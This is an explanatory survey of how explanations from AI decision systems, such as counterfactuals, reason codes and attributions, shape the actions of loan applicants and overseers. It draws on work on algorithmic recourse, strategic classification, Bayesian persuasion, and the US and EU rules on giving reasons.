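# How explanations from AI systems change what affected people and overseers do

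## Who receives an explanation, and what they can do with it

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make decisions about people, or to help their staff make them. An explanation of such a decision is an account of why the system produced its output. Much of the research on explanations is about whether they are accurate and whether people understand them. But people also act on explanations, and their actions can change the data that the system receives next, or the system itself. Work on these effects comes from machine learning, law, economics and the psychology of automation, and has no agreed name across these fields.

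A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system scores her application, and the bank rejects it in a letter that gives low income as the reason and advises her to raise her income. She is an affected person, someone about whom an AI system makes or informs a decision. She can change her features, the facts about her that the bank has on record, and apply again, but she cannot change the system.

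A manager at the same bank checks the system. According to the explanation he reads, it bases refusals on income and repayment history, which are sound grounds for a lender. As an overseer, he can accept or reject outputs, and he can change, restrict or stop the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls such an act an intervention, with examples ranging from correcting one output to retraining or redesigning the whole system. Some overseers are more closely involved in individual decisions than others. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a developer watches for drift over many cases and eventually retrains the model, and a compliance officer can order that retraining.

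The applicant also has a better chance than the manager of discovering a mistake. If the bank's advice is bad, she finds out when she reapplies, perhaps after following it for a year. A manager who wrongly believes that the system is sound takes no action, so the system keeps scoring everyone and nothing happens that could show him his mistake.

The provider runs the system and chooses the explanation each of them receives. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings such as debugging, where provider and reader want the same thing, from adversarial ones, where they don't. Their standard example of an adversarial setting is a loan refusal. The bank knows the customer may want to contest the decision, so it has little reason to reveal how its system really works. The manager's position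 is less clear, because he works for the bank, but whoever built or bought the system would probably like him to approve it.

### Four forms of explanation

Some invented numbers help here. Suppose the bank's decision rule, the function that turns recorded features into a score or a decision, is

$$\text{score} = \text{income in thousands of pounds} + 3 \times \text{years in current job}$$

and the bank lends at 60 or above. The applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for five years, so she scores 30 + 15 = 45. The bank could explain the refusal in any of these forms:

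- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of which changed features would have produced a different decision: "If your income had been £45,000, we would have offered you the loan."
- Reason codes are a short list of the features that counted most against her, without amounts: "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested; length of employment."
- A feature attribution is a set of numbers for how much each feature contributed. Against a typical applicant who only just passes, with £42,000 and six years in the job, hers is: "Income −12, years in job −3."
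- A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer. If the bank had such a model read her file, the trace might run: "Her income is low for the sum she wants and she has not been in the job long, so refusal looks right."

The counterfactual, the codes and the attribution are all true of the same rule, but she would do different things with each. The counterfactual gives her a target. The codes give her two topics but no amounts, and sometimes don't even show whether a value was too high or too low. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) points out that, under the official interpretation of the US credit rules, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short.

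The attribution puts income first only because of the comparison group. Suppose that all of this bank's applicants, both those who pass and those who fail, average £33,000 and eight years in the job. Compared with that average, her numbers are −3 for income and −9 for years in the job, so length of employment becomes the main reason. Barocas and colleagues note that the official interpretation suggests both comparisons as ways to find the principal reasons.

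A model generates a reasoning trace the same way it generates all its text, rather than computing it from a decision rule. Researchers have to test whether the trace matches what drove the answer.

### Faithful, convincing, useful

An explanation can have three properties that are easily confused. It is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, convincing if its reader believes it, and useful for acting if a reader who acts on it gets the result she needs. For an overseer, that result is the correction the system needs.

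The reason for a decision is often different from anything the person can do to change it. A lender that rejects everyone under 50 can accurately tell a 30-year-old why she was rejected, but she can't act on that for twenty years. An applicant can also be told what to change without being told why she was rejected. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) lists changes that would each win approval for a hypothetical rejected applicant. She could cut her credit cards from five to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The paper states that such actions do not reflect the main reasons for the prediction.

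Even a true counterfactual can leave out a lot, because it identifies what the affected person could most easily have changed. She may never learn that some other feature weighed far more heavily against her. Barocas and colleagues see two ideas of respect here. Reason codes work like a justification, on the view that she deserves to know what dominated the decision, while counterfactuals are closer to practical guidance.

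The danger for the manager is an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. Suppose the system uses postcode, but the explanation he reads mentions only income and repayment history. He approves the system, although he would have stopped it had he known it used postcode.

The loan applicant can manage with a less faithful explanation than the manager can. If the advice works, she gets her loan, whatever the system's real reasons were. The manager needs to know whether those reasons are sound, so an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless to him. He can also test the system directly, for instance by resubmitting old applications under a different postcode. Bordt and colleagues argue that in adversarial settings such tests usually make the explanation redundant. Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations, but still cautious. They say that explainability "may be" a precondition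 of effective oversight, and that an overseer needs real control over the system as well as understanding. Without that control, they warn, an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no means of doing it.

### Recourse, gaming and improvement

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed judging explanations by whether they help a person do three things: understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change for a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires explaining the system's internal logic. The £30,000 and £45,000 figures in the example above are theirs. In its general form, their counterfactual states that a person received a score because certain variables had certain values, and that if those variables had instead had other values, "and all other variables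 had remained constant", the score would have been different. Ideally, it changes as little as possible. Counterfactuals are easy to produce because they describe only the decision rule, so a provider doesn't need to know what causes what in an applicant's life. Most of the later problems with them come from leaving out this causal information.

Ustun and colleagues turned the third aim into an optimisation problem. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the outcome she wants from a fixed model, and later writers use the word for the advice as well. Write *x* for her features, *f* for the decision rule (with +1 for approval), *a* for a change to her features, and *A(x)* for the set of changes that are open to her. The best advice solves

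$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1.$$

The set of permitted changes, *A(x)*, excludes impossible ones, such as a lower age, half a credit card, or the loss of a doctorate. For linear decision rules, which add up weighted features as the invented bank does, Ustun and colleagues solve the problem exactly with an integer program. It returns either the easiest permitted change or a proof that no permitted change would work. Without that proof, a failed search would not show that no such change exists. They also show that a linear rule offers recourse to everyone if it uses only features that people can change and does not give everyone the same answer. If the rule includes even one feature that people cannot change, some of them may have no way to get approved for as long as the lender uses it. The easiest permitted change can also be unrealistic,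 such as a rise in income from $50,000 to $1 million.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) had already looked at the same situation from the decision-maker's side. In its opening example, a school admissions office might want to use the number of books in a household, because it predicts how well a child does at school. Parents who learn this can buy books that nobody reads. The paper calls this gaming and stresses that it need not be dishonest or against the rules. The field that grew from the paper, also called strategic classification, studies decision rules whose subjects change their features in response.

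Gaming is a change in features that alters the decision but not the quality being predicted. Improvement is a change in features that also raises that quality. An applicant who uses her wages to pay her debt down from $3,250 to $1,000 has smaller monthly repayments and becomes a safer borrower. If she instead opens the savings and retirement accounts and leaves them empty, she is exactly as risky as before. Both routes are on the same sample list, and the decision rule approves her for either one.

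Early work on strategic classification did not make this distinction. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a decision is correct when it matches what the person deserved on her original features, before she changed anything. Approving someone who had really become a better borrower would therefore count as an error. This definition fits spam filtering, which they used in their experiments, better than it fits lending. Later formal models cover how people respond to a published rule and when their response is improvement.

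### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues objected that advice of this kind rests on four unchecked assumptions about people's lives. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action in the world. The second is that the provider can compare unlike features, such as a year of employment and a thousand pounds, by looking only at how they are distributed in its data. The third is that the features matter for this decision and for nothing else in the person's life. The fourth is that the model stays the same over time, never counts an improvement in a feature against the person, and gives only yes-or-no answers.

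Their main example is a loan applicant who is told to raise her income, and the invented bank shows how the advice fails. She follows the letter's advice and takes a job that pays £45,000, but her years in the current job drop to zero. Her score is 45 + 0 = 45, the same as before, and the bank refuses her again. If she had stayed in her old job for two more years and got a rise to £39,000, she would have scored 39 + 21 = 60 and received the loan, with an income £6,000 lower than the letter specified. The counterfactual was true, but it held all other variables constant, and no action open to her did that.

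Even when the features are independent, the time it takes to change them affects which one the bank should mention. Say the applicant would qualify with either £5,000 more income or six more months in her job. If earning the rise would take six months of gruelling work, she should wait. If she needs the money now and can move to a better-paid job at once, the bank should mention income. The bank cannot tell which case applies without knowing much more about her, so it must either guess what is best for her or pry. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as another case of the same mismatch, in which the applicant changes a feature in a way the bank did not have in mind.

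Wachter and colleagues had recognized part of this problem and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) split the applicant's question in two. The decision rule is enough to answer "What profile would have led to receiving the loan?", but answering "What actions would have led me to develop this profile?" requires a causal model of how her features affect one another, which observational data alone cannot supply. They found that the vast majority of published methods answered the first question. The objection can therefore be met in principle, but doing so requires causal knowledge that a lender will seldom have.

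### Why providers explain at all

Providers often explain their decisions because the law requires it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to send an adverse-action notice with its specific principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Congress meant the notices to educate. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, adds that they help to expose discrimination and let people correct a lender's mistakes. It also repeats the rule that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered", which requires them to be faithful but not to offer usable advice. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that the bureau withdrew an earlier circular, on credit decisions by complex algorithms, on 12 May 2025, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance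 Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 circular among the documents affected. Withdrawing the circulars did not repeal the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from the statute and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted.

The older EU law on explanations is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 and gives people access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that this created no binding right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice decided otherwise in February 2025, in case C-203/22, and its ruling is current law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied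 to the data, and that providing a formula would not be enough. It added that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is very nearly a counterfactual explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty towards each of the two readers. *Article 86*, whose current text is on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives the applicant a right to explanation. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a listed high-risk system, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. For the manager, Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so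 that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop the system.

Articles 14 and 86 were both due to apply from 2 August 2026, but only Article 86 took effect then. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III (which include credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes) and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

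It is doubtful that Article 86 gives the applicant much today. The rules the Omnibus postponed include those that classify a system as high-risk. Another clause exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this means Article 86 doesn't apply to any credit-scoring system now in private use until its design changes significantly after December 2027, though a court might read the clause more generously to applicants. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

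## What a person does when told how the decision is made: the formal models

A person who knows the decision rule can work out which change would win her a better decision, and whether that change is worth the trouble. Strategic classification treats this as a game between her and the provider. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, sets out the standard order of play:

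1. The provider commits to a decision rule *f* and publishes it, without knowing who will apply.
2. Each person compares the rule with her own features *x* and chooses new features.
3. The provider applies the rule to the new features.

In the second step she makes what the field calls her best response:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x'} \; r \cdot f(x') - c(x, x')$$

Here *f(x′)* is 1 if the provider accepts someone with features *x′* and 0 if it doesn't, *r* is what acceptance is worth to her, and *c(x, x′)* is the cost of getting from *x* to *x′*. If she would already be accepted, she does nothing. Otherwise, she looks for the lowest-cost change that would get her accepted, and makes it if the cost is less than *r*. This is the recourse problem of Ustun and colleagues, except that she may decide not to make the change.

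The provider knows all this when it chooses the rule. In the original version, by Hardt and colleagues, it wants as few wrong decisions as possible once everyone has moved:

$$\min_f \; \Pr\left[\,h(x) \neq f(x^*)\,\right]$$

where *h(x)* is the decision a person deserves on her original features. Podimata summarises what they proved. If the cost of a move is just the difference between a price for the new profile and a price for the old one, the provider can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general there is no such guarantee.

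### A worked example

Suppose a lender scores people on two features, *a* and *b*, as 0.7*a* + 0.3*b*, and lends at 60. An applicant with *a* = *b* = 50 scores 50 and needs ten more points. Let the cost be the squared distance she moves, (Δ*a*)² + (Δ*b*)², so that one large change costs more than two moderate ones. Her cheapest route splits the effort in proportion to the weights:

$$\Delta a = 10 \times \frac{0.7}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 12.1, \qquad \Delta b = 10 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 5.2$$

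This costs about 172, compared with 204 if she worked on *a* alone. She will do it if the loan is worth more than 172 to her.

Now suppose that the lender's explanation reverses the two weights. She makes the same total effort but puts more of it into *b*, raising *a* by 5.2 and *b* by 12.1, and expects to score 60. Her true score is 0.7 × 55.2 + 0.3 × 62.1, or about 57.2, so the lender rejects her again. Her effort so far is 172. If she kept raising both in the same proportions until she passed, her total effort would be 329.

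She is worse off when the lender anticipates that people will raise their scores. Suppose the lender wants to lend only to people who scored 60 before they changed anything, and everyone values a loan just enough to climb ten points. At a threshold of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or above gets a loan, so the lender raises the threshold to 70. People who start below 60 can no longer reach it, and every decision is correct again. But someone who starts at *a* = *b* = 60 and deserves the loan must now climb ten points to get it. If she believes the reversed weights, she stops at 67.2 and doesn't get the loan.

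### When the change is an improvement

In the model so far, every change the applicant makes counts as gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a software company screens job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects, and applicants who learn this contribute more. The extra contributions count as improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, and as gaming if good engineers simply tend to contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

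Write *Y* for the quality that the provider wants to predict. Miller and colleagues measure the improvement that a rule brings about as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \text{ after people respond to } f\,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y\,\right]$$

and say that the rule incentivises improvement if this is above zero, and gaming if it is not. The measure is an average, so some people may game a rule that improves the group.

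Only a change to a causal feature, one that affects *Y*, can be an improvement. Miller and colleagues show that a rule can encourage improvement without using any causal features, as long as the easiest way to change the feature it does use is to change a causal one. Suppose that the company looks only at applicants' portfolios, which reflect skill but don't create it. If taking a course and then building a portfolio is less work than padding one, applicants will take the course, and their skill will rise.

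To design such a rule deliberately, the provider has to know what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove this by imagining a machine that, for any quality and any set of costs, either produces a rule that incentivises improvement or reports that none exists. If two features are directly linked in an unknown direction, the provider can ask the machine for a rule that improves the second when people can change only the first, at no cost. The machine will find one only if the first feature causes the second, so the result reveals the direction. Asking about each link in this way would reveal the direction of every cause in the system, which observational data alone generally cannot do. The proof assumes that a cause can always be changed in some way that raises its effect on average. The proof doesn't rule out good incentives, since a provider can run experiments to find the causes.

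Even a provider that knows the causes sees only features, and honest and dishonest effort can produce the same feature. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, asked which kinds of effort such a provider can still reward. For example, a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Studying is therefore the slower way to raise either mark alone.

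The teacher can still get the student to study by choosing the weights well. If each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5, so she studies. If the test counts for 70 per cent, studying still adds 2, but cheating in the test adds 2.1, so she cheats.

Sometimes no choice of weights will make the student study. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points. She could then replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that when such a swap saves effort, no grading scheme that rewards higher marks can make her study. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the marks is enough, and they give an efficient way to find the weights. They assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects the features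 and which kinds are worthwhile, which, as Miller and colleagues point out, is itself causal knowledge.

The student responds to the weights she has been told. If the teacher weights the marks equally but announces weights of 70 and 30, the student cheats. An inaccurate explanation can therefore lead to gaming under a rule that would have led to improvement if it had been explained accurately.

A provider can also discourage gaming by checking for it. *Transparency, Detection and Imitation in Strategic Classification* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) models a bank that decides on declared income, while repayment depends on real income. Overstating income is easier than earning more, but the bank is more likely to catch bigger lies, and an applicant who is caught loses the loan and pays a penalty. In the simulations, telling people the exact threshold did less damage when the bank was good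 at catching lies.

*Causal Strategic Classification (2023)* examines how a provider can learn a rule when both kinds of change are possible. Its algorithm has to predict how people will change their features in response to the rule and how those changes will affect the outcomes.

### When people have to guess the rule

Few providers publish their rules in full. An applicant usually has only a refusal letter, some general knowledge and perhaps the experience of friends. Podimata notes that no single model of partial information has become standard, and existing models differ considerably in what people are assumed to know. In *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification (2025)*, for example, people may be unsure of both the rule and how their own features affect one another.

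*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) models a provider that keeps its decision rule secret but chooses the rule as if everyone knew it. Each person sees a sample of other people's features and decisions, infers a rule from them, and makes her best response to the inferred rule. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the provider's error rate when people guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

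Even a small mistake about the threshold can do a lot of harm, because people who respond strategically do just enough to pass and so end up crowded together at the threshold. Take the lender with a threshold of 60 again, and suppose it chose that figure expecting everyone from 50 upwards to climb to it. If applicants believe the threshold is 59, those who start between 50 and 59 stop at 59, those between 59 and 60 stay where they are, and the lender rejects everyone who started between 50 and 60. The opposite mistake does less damage to the decisions. If applicants believe the threshold is 61, only those who start between 50 and 51 lose their loans, because they think it is out of reach, though others climb a point higher than they need to.

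Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever the share of people who get different decisions under an open rule and a secret one is more than twice the provider's error rate under the open rule. They also prove that the provider would accept all of these people under the open rule but rejects them under the secret one. The price can be negative when applicants' guesses about the secret rule lead to the rejection of people whom the open rule would have wrongly accepted.

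They tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, with simulated borrowers who could change six features. Keeping the rule secret lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when borrowers had seen few examples, and by about 4 even when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the deserving borrowers were refused loans they would have got under an open rule. One simulated borrower would have been approved if she had changed nothing, but nearly all her contacts on the site had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was refused.

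These losses depend on the provider's mistaken belief that people know the rule. Ghalme and colleagues show that a provider could allow for people's guesses if it could predict them, but they think this is unrealistic. Their model also treats every change people make as gaming.

### When a firm gains from openness

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, allow for improvement and find a different reason for a firm to publish its rule. A firm hires at a fixed wage and wants only talented workers, whom it can't identify directly. It looks at education, which makes anyone more productive and which talented people acquire more easily. It also looks at a feature that is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses. Anyone can change this second feature with almost no effort, and this is the situation in which firms say they need secrecy.

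While the rule is secret, applicants don't know which of many possible features the firm uses, so they don't start wearing glasses to get hired. The firm can still use glasses to tell talented applicants from the rest, and talented applicants have less reason to get an education. Once the firm publishes the rule, everyone wears glasses, so the firm can no longer use them to identify talent, and talented applicants need education to stand out.

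If education is much easier for talented people to get, only they get it, and the firm can tell the two groups apart. If it is only slightly easier, both groups get it and the firm hires both, which still benefits the firm if education raises productivity enough. So the firm may gain most from openness when the useless feature predicts talent well, since that is when talented people were relying on it.

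In most cases where the firm prefers openness, applicants prefer secrecy because they have to pay for the education. Both sides gain from openness when education is moderately expensive, talented people have only a slight cost advantage, and education adds enough to productivity. These results require a causal feature that people can turn to. If every feature in the rule were non-causal, like the glasses, publishing the rule would only destroy the firm's information.

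### Advice in place of the rule

Both of these models compare telling people everything with telling them nothing. A provider can also keep the rule secret and recommend an action. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) models this as Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which one party knows more than the other and chooses in advance how to reveal what it knows. The provider announces a policy for giving advice before it trains its rule. After receiving a recommendation, the applicant revises her beliefs about the rule and follows the advice only if that looks worthwhile.

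Their main example is a lender that would like people to pay off debt. Some invented numbers show how the policy works. A loan counts as +1 and a refusal as −1, so turning a refusal into a loan is worth 2, and paying off the debt costs 1. The applicant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that paying would turn a refusal into a loan. Otherwise, she would get the loan or be refused whether or not she paid.

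If the lender tells her nothing, paying brings an expected benefit of 0.6 for a cost of 1, so she doesn't pay. If it publishes the rule, she pays in the 30 per cent of cases where it helps. But the lender can do better for itself by recommending payment in all of those cases and also, with some probability *q*, in the cases where payment makes no difference. Writing *π* for the 30 per cent and *c* for the cost, Harris and colleagues show that she will still follow the advice if

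$$q = \min\left\{\frac{\pi\,(2 - c)}{c\,(1 - \pi)},\; 1\right\}$$

which here is about 0.43. She now receives the recommendation 60 per cent of the time, and half of the time it is useless to her. An even chance of gaining 2 is just worth a cost of 1, so she pays, and the lender gets twice as many repayments as it would by publishing the rule. The authors prove that the provider's advantage over both full disclosure and silence can be almost as large as the model allows.

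They also prove that the applicant is never worse off on average, but this is a weaker promise than it sounds. In the example she does exactly as well as if the lender had told her nothing, and she would have gained 0.3 on average from seeing the rule. (She does end up with less debt, which may be good for her in ways that the model leaves out.)

The conditions are demanding. The lender and the applicant must start with the same beliefs about the rule, the rule must be linear, and the lender must know the applicant's costs. Applicants must not compare their advice, since together they might reconstruct the rule. Above all, the applicant must know the lender's policy for giving advice and trust the lender to follow it. Knowing the policy includes knowing how often the advice is useless, information that refusal letters do not include.

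Harris and colleagues' lender cares about what people do, but a provider that cares about accuracy can also gain from partial disclosure. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), people start with the same beliefs about which rule the provider might be using, and the provider releases information that narrows the possibilities. According to Podimata, the paper shows how to do this so that qualified people learn enough to pass and unqualified people don't.

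### Explanations that never lead people to harm themselves

In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) study which kinds of explanation rule out responses that harm the affected person. They call a response non-harmful if it leaves her at least as well off as doing nothing, given the burden of the change and the decision she gets under the provider's true rule. The applicant who believed the reversed weights made a harmful response.

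They first consider explanations that give her a simplified copy of the rule. She treats the copy as the real thing and makes her best response to it. Write *g* for the true score, *s* for the copy's score and *x* for her starting point, and suppose that higher scores are better. If no possible set of costs is to lead her into harm, then for every change to *x′* that would truly raise her score,

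$$s(x') - s(x) \;\le\; g(x') - g(x).$$

In other words, the copy must never exaggerate what she would gain. The reversed weights fail this test because they predict a gain of ten points from a change that brings 7.2. Vo and colleagues point out that popular methods are not designed to pass it either. One of these is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the rule's behaviour around a single case. In a simulation with 100 people, one feature and a curved rule, LIME led 95 per cent of them to make themselves worse off. A closer approximation, which also captured some of the curve, led 49 per cent to do so. The rule was artificial, so these figures show that the problem can be severe but give little evidence of how common it is.

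Vo and colleagues propose instead to recommend a specific new profile and state truthfully what score it would get, as a counterfactual explanation does. The person makes the change only if the promised gain outweighs the burden to her, so the advice can't hurt her. In the same simulation, even randomly chosen recommendations harmed nobody. Vo and colleagues also prove that a set of recommendations can bring about any harmless responses that another kind of explanation would. The provider can choose the right recommendations only if people who look the same to it respond to the same explanation in the same way. Vo and colleagues suggest first asking customers about their preferences, such as whether they would rather take a driving course or install a tracking device in the car.

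The guarantee covers less than the word "non-harmful" suggests. It assumes that she can reach the recommended profile exactly, which the applicant who changed jobs for a higher income and lost her years of service could not do. It also assumes that the rule stays the same while she makes the change, although a lender may retrain its model on the behaviour of people who took its advice. The guarantee is only that she will be no worse off than if she had done nothing, so the provider may recommend a change that suits itself when an easier one would have been enough. Vo and colleagues train a system to choose recommendations that make the provider's predictions more accurate. On a German credit dataset, the predictions' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.90, compared with between 0.84 and 0.86 for ordinary counterfactuals, while the share of simulated applicants who found the advice worth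 following fell from 100 to 84 per cent. The definition also does not require the change to be an improvement, so advice to open two empty savings accounts would satisfy it.

### When people misread a true explanation

Most of these models assume that people reason perfectly from whatever they know. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) instead assumes that the provider discloses the true weights *θ* but people misjudge them. Each person makes her best response to the distorted weights *w(θ)*, within a fixed budget.

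For the distortion they suggest a formula that the economist Drazen Prelec devised to describe how people misjudge probabilities:

$$p(z) = \exp\left(-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}\right)$$

There is no distortion at *γ* = 1, and lower values of *γ* produce more distortion. The first weight is replaced by the value of *p* at that weight. Each later weight is replaced by the increase in *p* when that weight is added to the running total. With *γ* = 0.65, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become roughly 0.6 and 0.4, so the person underrates the important feature and overrates the minor one.

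This error is much smaller than reversing the weights, but it can still cause problems in six ways, depending on where she starts. The table shows this for the lender from the worked example, with a threshold of 60 and a budget of 175.

| Start (*a*, *b*) | True score | Score she believes she has | What she does | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 60 | 50.9 | 52.2 | Raises *a* by 9 and *b* by 6, at a cost of 117 | Reaches 59.0 and fails; 143 would have been enough |
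| 61, 39 | 54.4 | 52.2 | Makes the same changes | Reaches 62.5 and passes; 54 would have been enough |
| 50, 76 | 57.8 | 60.4 | Nothing, as she thinks she passes | Fails, for want of a change costing 8 |
| 70, 20 | 55.0 | 50.0 | Nothing, as she thinks passing would cost 192 | Fails; it would have cost 43 |
| 75, 30 | 61.5 | 57.0 | Spends 17 | Passes, as she would have anyway |
| 35, 80 | 48.5 | 53.0 | Spends 94 | Reaches 55.8 and fails; passing was beyond her budget |

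The first two people make identical changes and get opposite results. The first is strong on the minor feature, which she overrates, so she thinks she is closer to the threshold than she is. The second is strong on the important feature, which she underrates, so she thinks she is further away than she is. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove more generally that people who think the threshold is nearer than it is put too little into the features they underrate, and people who think it is further away put too much into the features they overrate.

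Such mistakes sometimes help a provider worried about gaming, because unqualified people fall short too. But Ebrahimi and colleagues show that the provider loses when the people who fall short are mostly qualified, and that it may do worse than with perfectly rational applicants even if it knows about the bias and adjusts its rule. In one numerical example where the provider adjusts, qualified applicants were better off with the bias than they would have been without it.

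## What happens when many people follow the advice: theorems and simulations

One applicant who follows a lender's advice hardly changes the lender's data. If thousands follow it, they can change how accurate the lender's decisions are, which rule the lender learns when it next retrains its model, and what score an applicant needs when loans are limited. Advice is performative when people change the data it is about by acting on it. Nearly everything known about these effects comes from theorems and simulations.

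### Accuracy with and without recourse

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, asked whether a decision rule makes more mistakes once the people it rejects receive recourse. They compare two error rates:

$$R_P(f) = \Pr\left[f(x_0) \neq y\right] \qquad\qquad R_Q(f) = \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y\right]$$

The risk without recourse, on the left, is the chance that the rule *f* is wrong about a person with her original features *x*₀. The risk with recourse, on the right, is the chance that it is wrong about her after she has had the opportunity to act on the advice, when her features are *x*. In both, *y* is +1 if she is qualified at that point and −1 if she isn't.

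The second rate depends on how the recourse action changes her chance of being qualified, and Fokkema and colleagues study the two extremes. In the compliant case, someone who acquires new features becomes as likely to be qualified as the people who already had them. In the defiant case, her chance doesn't change. Other writers call the defiant case gaming, but Fokkema and colleagues avoid the word because a person can follow useless advice in good faith.

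Suppose a lender rejects 100 people, each with a 10 per cent chance of being able to repay, so it is wrong about 10 of them. It then tells each person the smallest change that would get her approved, and all 100 make that change. This takes each person only to the decision boundary, where the lender is barely willing to approve her. If the lender's rule makes as few errors as possible, a person at that boundary has a 50 per cent chance of repaying.

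| | Able to repay | Lender's decision | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 10 | Rejects all 100 | 10 |
| After it, compliant case | 50 | Approves all 100 | 50 |
| After it, defiant case | 10 | Approves all 100 | 90 |

Theorem 1 of the paper is the general version. Write *A* for the event that the rule rejects a person and she then acts on the advice, and let *y* be her qualification before she acts. If *f* is the most accurate rule possible, the error rate rises by

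$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(A) - \Pr(A,\; y = +1) \quad \text{in the compliant case, and}$$

$$\Pr(A,\; y = -1) - \Pr(A,\; y = +1) \quad \text{in the defiant case.}$$

In the example, these are 50 − 10 = 40 and 90 − 10 = 80 extra errors. Neither can be negative, because the most accurate rule rejects only people who are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. The result holds regardless of who chooses to act, as long as bigger changes are harder to make. It also holds for rules that are close to the most accurate one, if a large enough majority of the people who act are unqualified. In a simulated population of two overlapping groups, the error rate rose from about 10 per cent to 31 per cent in the compliant case and 50 per cent in the defiant case.

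Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is "not reliably beneficial" and needs rethinking. But in the compliant case, the number of people able to repay has risen from 10 to 50, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean lower welfare.

If the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, the advice leaves its earnings unchanged. It earned nothing when it rejected all 100 people, and it earns nothing when it approves them and 50 repay. The error count goes up only because it compares the lender with one that never makes a mistake, which would have earned 10 before the advice and 50 after it. The theorem also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A real lender loses much more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan, so its boundary might be at a 90 per cent chance of repayment. In the compliant case, 90 of the 100 would then repay.

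The net effect on applicants is harder to work out. With the boundary at 50 per cent, 50 people get loans that they can repay and 50 get loans on which they default. Fokkema and colleagues rightly count default as a harm to the borrower too. Making the change was also a burden for every applicant. Whether the group is better off depends on the size of these harms and burdens, which the error rate does not include. In the defiant case, 90 people default and the lender loses 80, with no benefit to offset the harm.

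The lender could avoid the extra errors in the compliant case by advising people to continue until their chance of repayment was 95 per cent. It would then be wrong about only 5 of them, but each would have to do more than the rule requires. Some existing methods recommend going past the boundary, but Fokkema and colleagues point out that these methods were designed to give realistic or robust advice and did not consider the chance that a person is qualified.

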